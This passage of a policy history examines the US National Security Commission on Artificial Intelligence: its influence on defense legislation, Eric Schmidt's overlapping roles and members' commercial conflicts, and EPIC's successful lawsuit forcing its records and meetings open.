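The commissioners also had allies in Congress. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, the senior Democrat and Republican on a House subcommittee for military technology, had led the effort to create the commission, and they put some of its recommendations into the 2021 defense act, according to MeriTalk's *Reps Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*. At a House hearing in September 2020, the chairman welcomed four commissioners from a body "created by this committee". The commissioners also lobbied lawmakers to keep two provisions in the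 final defense bill, one for a steering committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials and one for university AI research, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations*.

Congress enacted a much smaller version of the commission's idea for a Digital Service Academy. Schmidt and Work had wanted the country to train technologists as seriously as it trains military officers. In section 1535 of the 2023 defense act, Congress created a DoD Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which despite its name is a scholarship program. Students get help with the cost of a technical degree and owe a period of service in return. With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, calls this a key NSCAI recommendation. The program is useful, but it serves only one department and did not establish a new institution.

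Representative Chrissy Houlahan won an amendment to the 2022 defense act that requires DoD to report every year on NSCAI's recommendations, according to With Honor. DoD could still reject the advice, but it had to tell Congress how it was responding.

Counts of the commission's successes in Congress should be read with care. Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* announces that a House committee had adopted eleven amendments to the 2022 act based on the commission's work, but a provision can still be dropped between a committee vote and the final law. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report says that Congress had adopted "a number of" the commission's recommendations in the 2021 act. Some of the adoptions the commissioners took credit for were partial, so a simple total would count partly adopted proposals the same as those adopted in full.

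### Eric Schmidt's two chairmanships

Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board from its founding in 2016 until 2020. He was also leading the commission by its first meeting in March 2019 (The Washington Times, 2019). The Innovation Board issued its AI ethics principles on October 31, 2019, and Schmidt spoke at a commission conference on November 5 (Klare, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, 2019). The commission published an interim report that month, with seven guiding principles of its own.

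The overlap made some of the advice look more independent than it was. The commissioners judged that DoD could be trusted with autonomous weapons partly because of its "commitment to strong AI ethical principles". The Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt also chaired, had proposed those principles. The commissioners also suggested them as a basis for international standards. The overlap doesn't make the principles wrong, but a commission with a different chair might have asked harder questions about whether DoD was following them.

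The more obvious concern is financial. Schmidt had spent years running Google, and the commission he led recommended large federal investments in AI, including a national research system built partly on cloud computing. The commission's members included the heads of Amazon's cloud business and Google Cloud's AI work, Oracle's chief executive, and the director of Microsoft's research labs. All four companies sell cloud services and could expect to benefit.

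There are reasonable replies to concerns about the members' commercial interests. Congress wanted people who knew how large organizations adopt AI, and few people learn that without working for a company that sells it. The commission also awarded no contracts. Schmidt filed a 38-page disclosure with ethics officials, though it helps the public weigh the advice only if the public can see it. The report was a bipartisan consensus of all fifteen members, including academics and former officials, but consensus is a weaker safeguard when several members' employers would gain from the same spending.

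### The lawsuit over records and meetings

The commission met in private for its first year. It received more than 100 briefings without opening a meeting to the public or publishing an agenda, while Schmidt's other panel, the Innovation Board, was holding public listening sessions on AI ethics. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy rights, asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. It sued in September 2019 after getting neither.

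On December 3, 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The government had argued that a purely advisory body didn't count. McFadden disagreed because Congress had called the commission an "independent establishment" in the executive branch, and the act covers any such establishment. He added that Congress knew how to write an exemption, since it had given one to a commission on cybersecurity in the same law.

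The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not require the commission to open its meetings. McFadden rejected this argument too, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He held that the commission had to both hand over old records on request and open up its current work, and he saw no conflict between the two.

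The commission then held five public plenary sessions, about 15 hours in all. By the time of its final report, it had released more than 2,500 pages of records and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. The commissioners cited these figures in their preface as proof of a commitment to transparency and did not mention that they had lost in court. EPIC settled the case in July 2021 and credited the lawsuit with forcing the meetings open (EPIC, 2021).

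The records included working group papers and commissioners' emails, and showed that Schmidt had filed his ethics disclosure. One internal working paper condemned the "draconian" results of China's surveillance but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The commissioners condemned Chinese surveillance in their final report. EPIC welcomed their proposals for risk assessments and independent audits, but objected that they had not asked Congress for any binding limits on how the government uses AI. The commission had already published its interim report before the public could watch it deliberate.

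### What outlived the commission

Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 to continue the commission's work with private money, and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, went on to run it. SCSP (2024), a white paper on AI research, still cited the commission's final report, using a copy in the University of North Texas's archive of defunct government websites. SCSP can keep making the commission's case as long as donors fund it. But it has no mandate from Congress, and as a private organization it doesn't have the disclosure duties that EPIC sued to enforce.

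Congress has since created other independent commissions, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have created a successor to NSCAI that reviews military AI from outside DoD. The Office of Rep. Moulton's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) describes two independent commissions in the 2022 defense act, one on emerging biotechnology and the other on how DoD plans and budgets. Either subject can involve AI, but neither commission took over NSCAI's remit.
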